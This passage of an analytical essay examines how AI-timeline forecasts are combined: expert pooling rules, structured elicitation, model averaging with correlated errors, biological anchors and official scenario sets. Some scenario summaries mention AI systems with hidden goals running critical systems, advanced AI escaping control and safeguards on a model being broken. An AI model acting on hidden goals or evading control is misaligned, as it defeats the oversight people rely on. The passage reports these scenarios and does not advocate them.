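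| Average the quantiles | 7% | 2037 to 2047 | 38% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1% | 2039 to 2045 | 61% |

All three pooled distributions have a median of 2042, so the median alone doesn't show which rule the analyst used. As the last column shows, averaging quantiles gives a 38% chance to the years from 2040 to 2044, even though each expert gives them only 2%.

Averaging probabilities makes sense when the experts have rival models and the policymaker can't tell which is right. If she gives each expert a 50% chance of being right, then by the laws of probability her own forecast must be 42%. The pooled curve also reflects how much the experts disagree. Its variance is 116, of which 16 comes from the experts' individual uncertainty and 100 from the distance between their forecasts. But the curve can be too wide when experts are individually well calibrated and each knows something the others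 don't.

Averaging quantiles is better suited to experts who share a model and differ only through errors that should cancel out. That is hard to believe here, because two experts estimating the same date with independent errors of about 4 years would be at least 20 years apart in fewer than 1 in 2,000 cases. At least one of them is probably overconfident, and a pooled distribution as narrow as theirs would be overconfident too.

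Combining forecasts by the geometric mean of their odds is reasonable when extreme probabilities reflect real knowledge. Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts, 10% with 1% and 10% with 0.1%. The ordinary average is about 5% for both pairs, although the lower forecast in the second pair is a tenth of that in the first. The geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. This method can't be used if anyone answers 0% or 100%, as many respondents to the AI Impacts survey did.

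Averaging dates did not work for the survey either. When respondents named the number of years until HLMI was 90% likely, the median answer was 50 years but the mean was about 457,000, because a few people entered enormous numbers. Adamczewski settled on the median, which gives the same result whether one applies it to years or to probabilities. But a minority's answers may not affect the median at all. Among respondents who gave a probability of full automation of labour within 20 years, the median was 2% and the mean was 12%. A government preparing for sudden mass unemployment would want to know about the respondents whose high estimates raised the mean. Adamczewski had very low confidence that the median was an improvement.

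### Structured protocols

Most AI surveys collect numerical answers through a form, which an analyst then processes. Risk analysts in fields such as nuclear safety and ecology often use more structured procedures, three of which are well known.

The first method, developed by Roger Cooke, weights experts by their performance on test questions whose answers the analyst knows and the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. If she is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below her 5th percentile, 45% in each of the two middle intervals, and 5% above her 95th. Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance.

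With ten test questions, an expert whose ranges miss one answer scores about 0.68. The score falls to 0.10 with four misses, two on each side, and to 0.002 with six. Cooke multiplies this score by a second one that rewards narrow ranges, so an expert can't get a high weight just by giving very wide ranges. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get a weight of zero. The final forecast is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities.

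Colson and Cooke (2017) tested performance weighting on 33 studies by calculating weights from some of the test questions and checking the resulting forecasts on the rest. On a combined measure of calibration and precision, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. Their advantage came from narrower ranges. Equal weights were better calibrated on the questions used for checking, so someone who mainly fears overconfidence might prefer equal weights.

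SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, relies on discussion. Experts first study the same summary of the evidence and write down their judgements privately. A facilitator then shows the group each expert's curve, and the experts explain their differences. They then agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion. The facilitator tells them what the agreed curve implies so that they can correct it. AI Impacts' respondents could not correct their curves in this way. But SHELF's result can depend on who argues most forcefully, and the method produces no individual scores that would reveal this.

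IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts give private estimates, see the others' anonymous answers, discuss the evidence and the meaning of the question, and then give second private estimates, which the analyst averages. Victoria Hemming and colleagues (2018) tested it with 76 people who predicted 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef. Group averages almost always beat individuals, and discussion improved the estimates further, partly by removing ambiguities in the questions. This is promising for AI surveys, because discussion would at least reveal that people were interpreting "every task" and "every occupation" differently. But the evidence comes from questions whose answers were known soon afterwards.

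### Short tests for long forecasts

Cooke's method needs test questions that require the same skill as the real questions, but the test questions available for a forecast of AGI are about next year's benchmark scores or company revenues.

Short-run forecasts may reveal little about longer-run disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median predictions for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. These differences would be hard to detect given the error in METR's measurements. But the median dates for a horizon of eight hours were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. A scoring rule based on 2026 would barely distinguish between these views.

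How accurate forecasters appear also depends on which questions are scored. AI Futures Project found that forecasters in its 2025 survey were about right on benchmarks, underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. An analyst who scored only the benchmarks would trust these forecasters' date of 2030 for human-level AI more than one who scored the other questions. AI Futures Project itself calls it naive to trust the date because the benchmark forecasts were good.

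Short-run questions help identify forecasters whose ranges are far too narrow, a habit that probably carries over to longer forecasts. They are less useful for choosing between two careful forecasters who agree about next year but disagree about what will happen once AI does most AI research.

### Months of debate without agreement

Long-run disagreements that track records can't settle may persist even after debate. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists estimated the chance of catastrophes by 2100 and had an incentive to persuade one another. The organisers' report, quoted by the research group Convergence Analysis, describes millions of words of debate over several months, but the groups did not converge. At the end, the median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by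 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%.

AI researchers are rarely trained forecasters, and superforecasters rarely know much about AI. These gaps are the simplest explanation but can only be part of it, because months of discussion should have narrowed both.

The two groups may also have started from different comparisons. Good forecasters usually begin with how often something has happened in similar cases, but Convergence Analysis points out that AI risk has no obvious set of similar cases. Comparing AI with earlier technologies gives a very low starting estimate, while comparing it with the arrival of a more intelligent species gives a much higher one. New facts about AI do little to show which comparison is right.

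The specialists' higher estimates might reflect who enters the field as well as what they learned there, because people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to study its dangers. Nobody could reward participants for being right about 2100, so they also had less reason to give up a favourite view.

Superforecasters are not always more sceptical than experts in their forecasts of AI capability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review of the evidence, describes a pilot study on whether AI progress could soon speed up enough to fit six years of advances into two. AI forecasting experts gave this a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%. But on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, superforecasters expected AGI slightly earlier than experts did.

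The institute tried again with a smaller group of 22 people, half of them concerned about AI and half sceptical, and published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The participants then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point.

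## Combining models that share assumptions

A policymaker with several models of AI progress can average their forecasts, as an analyst pools experts' distributions. The average reflects disagreement between the models, which no single model's range does. But it can't account for an error that all the models share, and AI forecasts have many inputs in common.

### Uncertainty within and between models

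Suppose three models project how long AI will take to reach some milestone. The first gives 1 year with a standard deviation of 0.5 years, the second 3 years with a standard deviation of 1, and the third 8 years with a standard deviation of 3. An analyst who gives each model a weight of one third gets a combined mean of 4 years. The variance of the combined distribution has two parts:

total variance = average variance within the models + variance between their means

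Squaring the models' standard deviations gives variances of 0.25, 1 and 9, which average 3.4. The three means lie 3, 1 and 4 years from the combined mean, so the squared distances are 9, 1 and 16, which average 8.7. The combined variance is the sum of the two averages, 12.1, which gives a standard deviation of 3.5 years. Differences between the models' means account for 72% of the combined variance.

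Better data on the models' parameters would therefore help little. If the modellers learned every parameter exactly but still couldn't tell which model was right, the standard deviation would fall only from 3.5 years to 2.9 years. Learning that the first model was right would cut it to 0.5 years.

### Three ways to weight the models

Bayesian model averaging weights each model by how well it predicted the data:

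weight of a model ∝ its prior probability × the probability it gave to the data

The second factor averages over all the parameter values the model allowed before anyone saw the data. A flexible model that could have matched almost any data therefore gets less credit for matching the actual data.

Small differences in fit can produce extreme weights. In the earlier comparison of four curves for the time horizon, the predictive scores differed by at most about 6 points. Bayesian model averaging doesn't use quite the same scores, but a 6-point gap in the logarithm of the second factor would favour the better model by 400 to 1. With ten times as much data and the same average advantage per data point, the weaker model would get almost no weight. That is the right result if one of the models is true, but if none is, the method still eventually gives almost all the weight to whichever model is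 closest to the truth, however far away that is. The variance between models then shrinks towards zero, and the analyst becomes very confident in a wrong model.

Stacking chooses all the models' weights together. The analyst holds out part of the data, has every model predict it, and picks the weights that give the combined prediction the best score. If no model is true, stacking can keep two wrong models whose errors offset each other. Adding an exact copy of a model doesn't increase its total weight, because the copies split the original's weight. But the held-out data have to resemble the future the analyst wants to forecast. Rival curves for the time horizon hardly differ over the few months that anyone could hold out, so many sets of weights would score almost equally well and still give very different dates.

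Weighting models equally avoids the errors that come from estimating weights on a short record. But the weights never adjust to how well each model forecasts, and the average depends on which models people happened to build. Adding two more versions of the model that projects 8 years, both giving the same figure, would raise the average wait from 4 years to 5.6 without adding any evidence.

With all three methods, the weights add up to 100%, so the combined forecast still gives zero probability to any outcome that every model excludes.

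### When ten models count as two

Suppose n models estimate the same date. Each model's error has variance s², and the errors of any two models have correlation r, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. The error of the average then has variance

(1/n²) × (n × s² + n(n − 1) × r × s²) = s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The first term in the bracket adds up the models' own variances, and the second adds what each pair has in common. The average of m independent models would have an error variance of s²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent models:

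m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent models. A thousand would count as slightly less than 2, because the effective number of models can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation.

If each model's error has a standard deviation of 5 years, averaging ten models with independent errors reduces it to 1.6 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces it only to 3.7 years. The analyst can't detect this correlation from how much the models disagree, because a shared error moves them all together. The ten estimates would scatter around their own average with a standard deviation of only about 3.5 years. An analyst who assumed independence would divide 3.5 by the square root of ten and report an error of 1.1 years, less than a third of the true figure.

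The three-model example has the same weakness. If all three models also shared an error with a standard deviation of 3 years, the total standard deviation would be 4.6 years instead of 3.5, and a forecaster could not detect the difference from the models' outputs.

### What climate scientists learned about agreement

Climate scientists have studied how to combine models that share assumptions for much longer than AI forecasters have. Research centres around the world run the same experiments on their models and pool the results in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). Climate scientists call this collection an ensemble of opportunity because it contains whatever models exist, rather than a set designed to cover the plausible possibilities evenly.

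In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) grouped models by how closely their simulated patterns of temperature and rainfall matched. The groups reflected much of the models' ancestry. Models from the same institution resembled one another, as did models with versions of the same atmospheric component and successive versions of one model. A follow-up, *Generation CMIP5 and how we got there* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013), found that newer models matched observations better, but most had inherited a lot from their predecessors and some shared code with other models. Part of any agreement between the new generation and the old one is therefore inherited.

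In *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, Kuma and colleagues (2022) traced the code of climate models and concluded that the models were more dependent on one another in the sixth CMIP generation than in the fifth, as centres contributed more runs of the same model. Several sixth-generation models also project much more warming from a given rise in carbon dioxide than assessments based on several lines of evidence do. If the ensemble includes many models related to these, a simple average counts their high estimates several times.

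Reto Knutti and several colleagues proposed a remedy in 2017, which weights models for both skill and independence. In simplified form, the weight of model i is proportional to

exp(−Dᵢ²/a²) / (1 + the sum over all other models j of exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/b²))

Here Dᵢ is the distance between model i's output and observations, so a poor match shrinks the numerator. Sᵢⱼ is the distance between models i and j. A model unlike any other has a denominator of about 1, while two identical models each have a denominator of 2 and together get the weight of one model. The analyst must choose a and b, which set how quickly the weight falls with distance.

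A simpler option is to drop closely related models. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) uses public information about shared components to pick a subset of models that there is no reason to treat differently. It then adds a term for the unknown difference between the real climate and a representative model, which covers what all the models miss. Weighting for independence can't account for these shared errors, because it only corrects for counting the same model more than once.

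Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, examined three arguments for trusting a prediction more because models agree on it. The first is that the prediction is probably true, because the ensemble covers the possible models well or has a good record. The second is that the models would be unlikely to agree if the prediction were false. The third is that the evidence is more secure, because it doesn't depend on any one model's assumptions. Parker found that the climate models of the time did not meet the conditions for any of these arguments. Other evidence, such as basic physics and measured warming, can still support a prediction the models agree on.

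Agreement among models is much stronger evidence when the models are independent. Suppose each of four models has an 80% chance of predicting AGI by 2040 if AGI will arrive by then, and a 40% chance if it won't. One such prediction doubles the odds that AGI will arrive by 2040. Four independent predictions multiply the odds by 16, which raises a starting probability of 50% to 94%. If the other three models are copies of the first, the four predictions together only double the odds, and the probability rises to 67%.

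The philosopher Dethier agrees with most of Parker's conclusion but makes an exception for hypotheses that exclude one another. The problem arises when hypotheses overlap. If every model gives a date between 2030 and 2035, they all imply that AGI will arrive by 2036, by 2040 and by 2060, so their agreement doesn't show which of these claims deserves more confidence. Agreement would be more informative about whether automated research makes each doubling of progress shorter or longer than the last, because both can't be true. Models of AI progress currently disagree about that.

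### Which AI forecasts share inputs

Analysts can trace the inputs to AI forecasts. They can't group the forecasts by output, as Masson and Knutti did with climate models, because the output is often a single date. The table covers several of the forecasts described so far. "Continued scaling" is the premise that AI systems keep getting more capable as developers use more computing power.

| Forecast | Inputs it shares with others | What it takes from other people's forecasts |
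|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon trend | METR's measurements | – |
| AI Futures Model | METR's time horizons, Epoch AI's capability index, continued scaling | One author partly defers to other forecasters |
| METR's model of research automation | Continued scaling | Some parameter ranges |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR's time horizons, continued scaling | OpenAI's projection of its compute spending |
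| *GATE* | Epoch AI's work on compute, continued scaling | – |
| *My AI Opinions* | METR's time horizons | Mostly defers to the AI Futures Project |

The three anchors of the AI Futures Model gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues call "a somewhat encouraging sign" of robustness. But the anchors share data as well as equations. The time horizon anchor uses METR's tests, and Kokotajlo's lower bound for coding uplift comes from another METR study. The revenue anchor uses Epoch's index, which Kokotajlo also used to correct the growth rate of uplift for one unusually strong system. That correction gave a doubling time of about three and a half months. He chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought uplift was growing more slowly. Any similarity between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's current doubling times is therefore partly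 a result of that deference.

Deferring to well-informed people is a sensible way to reach a good estimate, but it is a mistake to count the resulting estimates as independent. Expert surveys probably contain a lot of hidden deference, because respondents read about METR's trend and one another's forecasts but don't report which of these influenced their answers.

### Does a shift across methods strengthen the signal?

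In RAND's review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues report that expected dates for AGI have moved earlier in surveys, on forecasting platforms and in models based on computing power. They conclude that the consistency of the shift "across independent methods strengthens the signal", but warn that all the methods have significant limitations. The date from the AI Impacts survey moved from 2060 in the 2022 round to 2047 in the 2023 round. The median on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. One influential compute-based model gave a date around 2050 when it appeared in 2020 and gives about 2030 with newer data.

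There is a reasonable case for this conclusion. The methods work differently, so a coding mistake in a model can't affect how a survey words its questions. Many errors also stay the same over time. An odd definition may put a survey's date decades too late, but if the organisers repeat the question, the change between rounds can still be informative. The shift appears under different definitions too, since the survey's date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Studies of old predictions also found that forecasters tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever someone asks them. This well-known bias makes dates later as the years pass, so it can't explain why they have become earlier.

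The argument against is that the methods aren't independent. People who answer surveys, trade on forecasting platforms and build models all follow the same AI releases and benchmark results, and Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts on the platforms often move quickly after a major release. If the benchmarks overstate how useful AI systems are in practice, forecasts from all three methods will move too far in the same direction. The review also warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors, and that compute-based forecasting has few independent models. It mentions an "independent European policy assessment", published by RAND, which concluded that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040 or earlier, but that assessment reviewed the same evidence.

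Data from outside this group have been less consistent. The review cites a randomised trial by METR in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools in early 2025, although they believed the tools made them 20% faster. METR later estimated a speed-up of 4% to 20%. This measure has therefore also moved towards faster progress, but by much less than most staff surveys suggest.

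Nobody has measured the correlation between the three methods' errors. At a correlation of 0.3, the three would count as 1.9 independent methods, and at 0.7, as 1.25. The joint shift is therefore somewhat better evidence than a shift in one method. It is good evidence that AI progress surprised informed people, but much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because the survey and Metaculus forecasts were still 14 years apart after both had moved.

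### Biological anchors: a weighted ensemble

The compute-based model whose forecast moved from around 2050 to 2030 is also the best-known weighted ensemble in AI forecasting. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. She first estimated how many computing operations the training would take with 2020 algorithms. Because nobody knew this number, she used six hypotheses based on biology and gave each a probability.

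| Hypothesis | Basis for the estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | Computation in a human brain during childhood | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | Brain-like network that learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 20% |
| Genome anchor | Network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Hours or days of experience at a time | 30% |
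| Long-horizon neural network | Months or years of experience at a time | 15% |
| Evolution anchor | Computation in all animals' brains over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | More computation than the evolution anchor predicts | 10% |

The horizons here measure how much experience a system needs before it gets useful feedback, which is different from METR's time horizon.

The weights add up to 100%, and Cotra derived several of them by subtraction. She thought there was a 90% chance that the compute estimated by the evolution anchor would be enough, and an 80% chance that the compute estimated for the long-horizon network would be. The four hypotheses requiring the least compute already had 65%, which left 15% for the long-horizon network and 10% for the evolution anchor. These are judgements, and she could see how someone else might put the 80% estimate closer to a third.

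She made one adjustment that resembles Bayesian model averaging. If transformative AI could be trained with about 10²³ operations, the amount used to train the game-playing system AlphaStar, some company would probably have done it already. She therefore ruled out amounts that small and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon network's, and she took these losses into account when choosing the weights.

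The six hypotheses are less diverse than they look. The three neural network hypotheses and the genome anchor all use the same estimate of how much computation a transformative system would need to run, so 75% of the weight depends on that estimate. All six use the same forecast of how fast computing power and algorithms would improve.

That forecast turned out to be the main error. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but later data showed 10.7-fold growth. Most of the gap came from algorithms, whose efficiency grew by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she had forecast. Cotra had spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. That rate was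 itself much too low, and she reduced it further because researchers can't directly optimise for a transformative task that no system yet performs.

A simplified calculation shows how this error affected the ensemble. GPT-3, the most advanced AI system in 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. The table shows how long training compute would take, at steady growth, to rise from that level to three possible requirements.

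| Operations required | At 3.6-fold growth a year | At 10.7-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ (short-horizon median) | 14 years | 8 years |
| 10³⁵ | 22 years | 12 years |
| 10³⁸ (long-horizon median) | 27 years | 15 years |

The real model gives later dates because it assumes that growth in spending slows, but the pattern is the same. At the growth rate Cotra expected, switching from the short-horizon to the long-horizon hypothesis adds about 13 years. Correcting the growth rate removes 7 to 12 years from every row. The weighted average accounted for uncertainty about which hypothesis is right but not for uncertainty about growth rates, because it used a single value for each rate. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the model for this and called it overconfident.

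The weights on the anchors had surprisingly little effect on the model's median date. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the medium-horizon hypothesis hardly changes that date, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. Critics who attacked the stranger anchors were therefore disputing a part of the model that barely affected its median.

In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson revised the forecast to include the effect of AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put data from Epoch AI into Davidson's version and got about 2030. This agrees with many current forecasts, but several of them also rely on Epoch's data, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 by 2022. In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI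 research that year, and soon afterwards she described her forecasts for AI's software skills as already much too conservative.

### How to set residual probability

Cotra's 10% for "none of these" is a residual probability, reserved for the case that every model considered is wrong. She thought 25% would also be defensible but could not see a good argument for 50%. She assumed that in this case nobody would develop transformative AI this century. The residual therefore covered only errors that would make AI arrive later, although the largest error in the model made its forecast dates too late.

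Suppose an ensemble gives a 10% chance of AGI by 2030 and 50% by 2040, and an analyst reserves 20% for the case that all its models are wrong. If the analyst assumes AGI never arrives in that case, the combined chance falls to 8% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. If the analyst instead assumes a 25% chance by 2030 and 50% by 2040 in that case, the combined chance rises to 13% by 2030 and stays at 50% by 2040. The same 20% reserve can make an early date more or less likely, so a forecaster should state both its size and the probabilities assumed if the models are wrong.

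Lifland's adjustments to the AI Futures Model show that whether to move a forecast earlier or later can depend on the milestone. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, his January 2026 median for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's. His median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was a year and a half earlier, because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. When a forecaster knows what a model leaves out, a specific correction like this is better than a general residual, which is for omissions that nobody can name.

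No formula gives the size of the residual, but the analyst can check it against how far past corrections moved the forecast. In July 2025, corrections to the AI 2027 model helped move Lifland's own median for AGI from about 2031 to 2033, so a successor to that model with no allowance for mistakes would be hard to defend. The residual should also grow with the length of the forecast, because more can happen that the models don't cover. If changing the residual from 5% to 25% would reverse a decision, the decision maker needs to know that more than she needs a best guess of its size.

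Surprises should also raise the residual. Bayesian model averaging can't do this by itself, because the hypothesis that none of the models is right doesn't assign a probability to the data, so the analyst has to supply one. Suppose the residual is 10%, and an event occurs that the models together gave a 2% chance. If someone who distrusted all the models would have given it a 10% chance, Bayes's rule raises the residual to 36%. If the residual had started at zero, it would stay there however badly the models failed.

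Another approach is to widen the whole forecast with a shared error term, as *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* does with its unknown discrepancy. The three-model example does this with its shared error of 3 years. A shared error term suits moderate errors in either direction, while a separate residual is better for the chance that the future looks nothing like any of the models. A forecaster can use both as long as they don't count the same errors twice.

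### Building models that differ on purpose

Reweighting an ensemble can't add a possibility that none of its models includes, so someone has to build a model that does. The easiest way to enlarge an ensemble is to vary the parameters of an existing model, as climate scientists do on a large scale. But all the versions share the same equations, as do all the runs of a Monte Carlo simulation.

A more useful method is to list the assumptions that the current forecasts share and build at least one credible model that rejects each of them. For AI, the list might produce models that:

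- measure progress by AI's success at real work inside companies instead of by METR's tasks
- treat better algorithms as useful only when compute grows with them, instead of multiplying the two
- have investment in AI collapse before AI can pay for its own expansion
- require a new kind of AI system, whose arrival doesn't depend smoothly on compute

Sarma and colleagues say that their analysis largely assumes continued investment and scaling. They note that credit tightening, public backlash or a technical plateau, among other things, could end the current boom, but they don't develop that alternative in detail, which is an obvious gap. They recommend involving econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology in AI forecasting. These experts might question premises that AI researchers take for granted.

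Modellers can also change one thing at a time, for example by pairing each of two data sources with each of two sets of equations to make four models. If switching the data moves the forecast date by six years and switching the equations moves it by one, the next study should be about the data. Existing forecasts rarely allow this comparison because they differ in their data, equations and milestones at once.

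METR's model of research automation is partly independent of forecasts based on time horizons because it doesn't use them. Its median date of 2032 agrees with other early forecasts, and that agreement is stronger evidence than another forecast based on time horizons would be. But the model still assumes rapid growth in compute until 2029, so its result doesn't indicate whether the forecast dates would still be early without that growth.

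Modellers who see the other forecasts first may adjust doubtful inputs until their own answer looks reasonable, and the ensemble will then converge without any new evidence. Teams can avoid this by fixing their inputs before they compare results. They can then discuss the differences and publish both the original and the revised dates, so that readers can see how much of the final agreement came from the discussion.

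Models built to disagree shouldn't automatically get equal weights. A team told to assume an investment collapse will forecast a late date for reaching a given capability, but that doesn't make a collapse more likely. If nobody can defend a probability for the collapse, the analyst can still report the models' forecasts without averaging them.

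## Scenario families without probabilities

Some analysts describe several possible futures without assigning probabilities to them. Readers can then prepare for each future without first agreeing on how likely it is. But the analysts still have to choose which futures to describe, and that choice depends partly on judgements of likelihood, even if nobody writes them down.

### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

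The UK Government Office for Science built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 using morphological analysis, a method for working out which outcomes of several uncertain factors can occur together. With the help of more than 70 experts, the office chose five very important, hard-to-predict factors: AI's capability, access to it, its safety, its adoption, and geopolitics. It then described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each factor in 2030.

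Five factors with two outcomes each give 2⁵, or 32, combinations. The office compared each pair of outcomes and eliminated the combinations it found implausible or incoherent. This is efficient because ruling out one pair removes all 8 combinations that contain it. Thirteen combinations remained, and the experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. Even a likely combination could therefore be left out because it resembled another.

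For the June 2026 set, the office separated job losses from adoption, which made six factors. It rewrote all the scenarios but kept many of the old themes, and grouped the five scenarios into three capability trajectories.

| Trajectory to 2030 | Scenario | Distinctive features |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | Slow Burn | Limited adoption, few job losses, most harms contained |
| Progress slows | Open Frontier | Freely available models nearly match the best ones, and misuse is widespread |
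| Progress continues | Augmented Growth | People stay involved in most work, and allies share safety standards |
| Progress continues | Transformation Economy | AI replaces many office workers, and the profits go abroad |
| Progress takes off | Take-Off | Countries race one another, and AI systems with hidden goals run critical systems |

Scenarios with the same capability trajectory show how much depends on other factors. On the office's scale from 1 to 5, Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, but Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier scores 2. In Open Frontier, unlike in Slow Burn, criminals generally have the advantage over defenders.

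The fastest trajectory has only one scenario, so it allows no such comparison. Take-Off scores 5 for capability and 1 for security. Its closest predecessor in the 2023 set scored 4 for safety, but the office lowered the score when it merged that scenario with another. The current set has no scenario in which AI outperforms experts at nearly everything and stays under control. The office says only that safety measures tend to lag behind capability, but a reader could easily conclude from the set that very advanced AI always escapes control.

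### The OECD's four classes

Another official family comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four classes of scenario, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They based these on published research, interviews with nine experts and extrapolated trends, using information up to October 2025. Each class has a historical precedent. Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster around 1960, the discovery of antibiotics slowed after an early boom, computer chips improved steadily for five decades, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell at an accelerating rate.

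The UK scenarios differ in access, security and geopolitics, but the OECD scenarios differ only in what AI systems can do. They describe this using the OECD's nine capability indicators, which cover skills such as language, problem solving and physical manipulation. On each indicator, level 5 is roughly human performance, and the best systems of late 2024 were at level 2 or 3.

Annex D of the paper adds a time horizon path for each class. The calculation starts from GPT-5, whose 80% horizon was 26 minutes, and from a doubling time of seven months. Applying the paper's rules from October 2025 gives these 80% horizons for mid-2030:

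| Class | Rule | 80% horizon | Problem solving | Robotic intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | One more doubling, then no change | 52 minutes | 2 | 2 |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | about 11 hours | 3 | 2 |
| Continues | The horizon doubles every seven months | about 110 hours | 4 | 3 |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | over a month | 5 | 4 |

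Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% "relatively arbitrary" and show how other values change the dates. At 30%, the capabilities of the accelerating class would arrive in 2027 instead of 2030. At 3% they would arrive in 2034, and with no acceleration in 2037. Knowing a scenario's class therefore gives little indication of when its capabilities would arrive.

The units can also mislead. Hobbs and colleagues don't extrapolate beyond one month, because they doubt the measure works for longer tasks. Their month is 43,830 minutes, which counts every hour of the day and night, while METR's work-month is 167 hours. The paper's 50% horizon of 24 days for the continuing class is therefore about 576 hours, or almost three and a half work-months of human labour.

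Each class also has two variants in which progress is uneven. In Forgetful AI, a variant of the continuing class, developers fail to give AI systems a good memory. The systems also score lower on problem solving and social interaction, because both depend partly on remembering what happened before.

The two families differ most in their slowest scenarios. The UK's slowest trajectory resembles the OECD's slowing class, because AI still completes tasks that take people days. The UK family has no scenario in which progress stalls, since even its lowest capability score represents systems substantially better than those of 2026.

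### Ten endings or one story

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, began with 25 factors and cut them to nine. It dropped some, such as a global economic crisis, because they were mainly causes of the others, and some, such as job losses, because they were mainly consequences. It then treated each remaining factor as a yes-or-no question, which gave 512 combinations of answers. CFG filtered these and grouped them by similarity.

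CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether automated research rapidly increases capability and whether one developer dominates. In the Plateau scenario, a shortage of good data slows progress until the leading company gambles on one enormous training run in 2027. In one ending, the new system is only slightly better and AI stocks collapse. In the other, the training run succeeds and a rival releases a similar system. A research collective then breaks the rival system's safeguards, and hackers use the unprotected versions.

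CFG explains some of its filtering rules, which is unusual and shows readers where it used judgement. It left out futures with powerful, freely available models and no large-scale misuse because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because it thought those futures unlikely. Anyone who counts the scenarios with misuse will therefore overestimate how likely CFG thinks misuse is.

Under another rule, CFG assumes that without an international agreement, one developer can't be at least a year ahead of all others while the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. This follows if the developer in front is American, but both conditions can hold if it is Chinese, so the rule excludes a future that many governments would want to consider.

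AI 2027 instead presents a single detailed story that splits into two endings only late on. Its authors set it in the year they then considered most likely for AGI, but their medians were later. Daniel Kokotajlo's was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was about 2031.

The most likely year for a milestone can come before the median because the milestone can be late by many more years than it can be early. Suppose a forecaster in April 2025 had a median of April 2029, and the logarithm of the waiting time was normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.7. Her most likely calendar year would be 2027, with a probability of 18%, just ahead of 2028 with 17%. But she would also think it 70% likely that the milestone would come after 2027. Someone who read only a scenario set in 2027 would get a poor idea of what she expected.

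Writing a single story requires working out what happens month by month, which can expose gaps that a short summary would hide. Readers can also check the story in detail later. But each added detail makes the whole story less probable. A story with ten independent steps, each 80% likely, has only an 11% chance of happening as written.

### Three reasons for leaving probabilities out

The official bodies give different reasons for not assigning probabilities. The Government Office for Science says that estimates of likelihood are outside the scope of its report, and that calculating probabilities can't resolve this kind of uncertainty. Hobbs and colleagues say that AI progress is too uncertain for anyone to assign accurate likelihoods to their scenarios.

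Great uncertainty is the weaker argument for omitting probabilities, because people can hold a rough view even when an exact figure is hard to defend. Both documents contain such views. The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed generally expected capabilities in line with the slowing or continuing class, although they thought a much wider range was plausible. This is a rough ranking of the four classes. The UK office says it expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI. In Open Frontier, many companies and nations compete at that level, so the office is in effect calling that part of the scenario unlikely.

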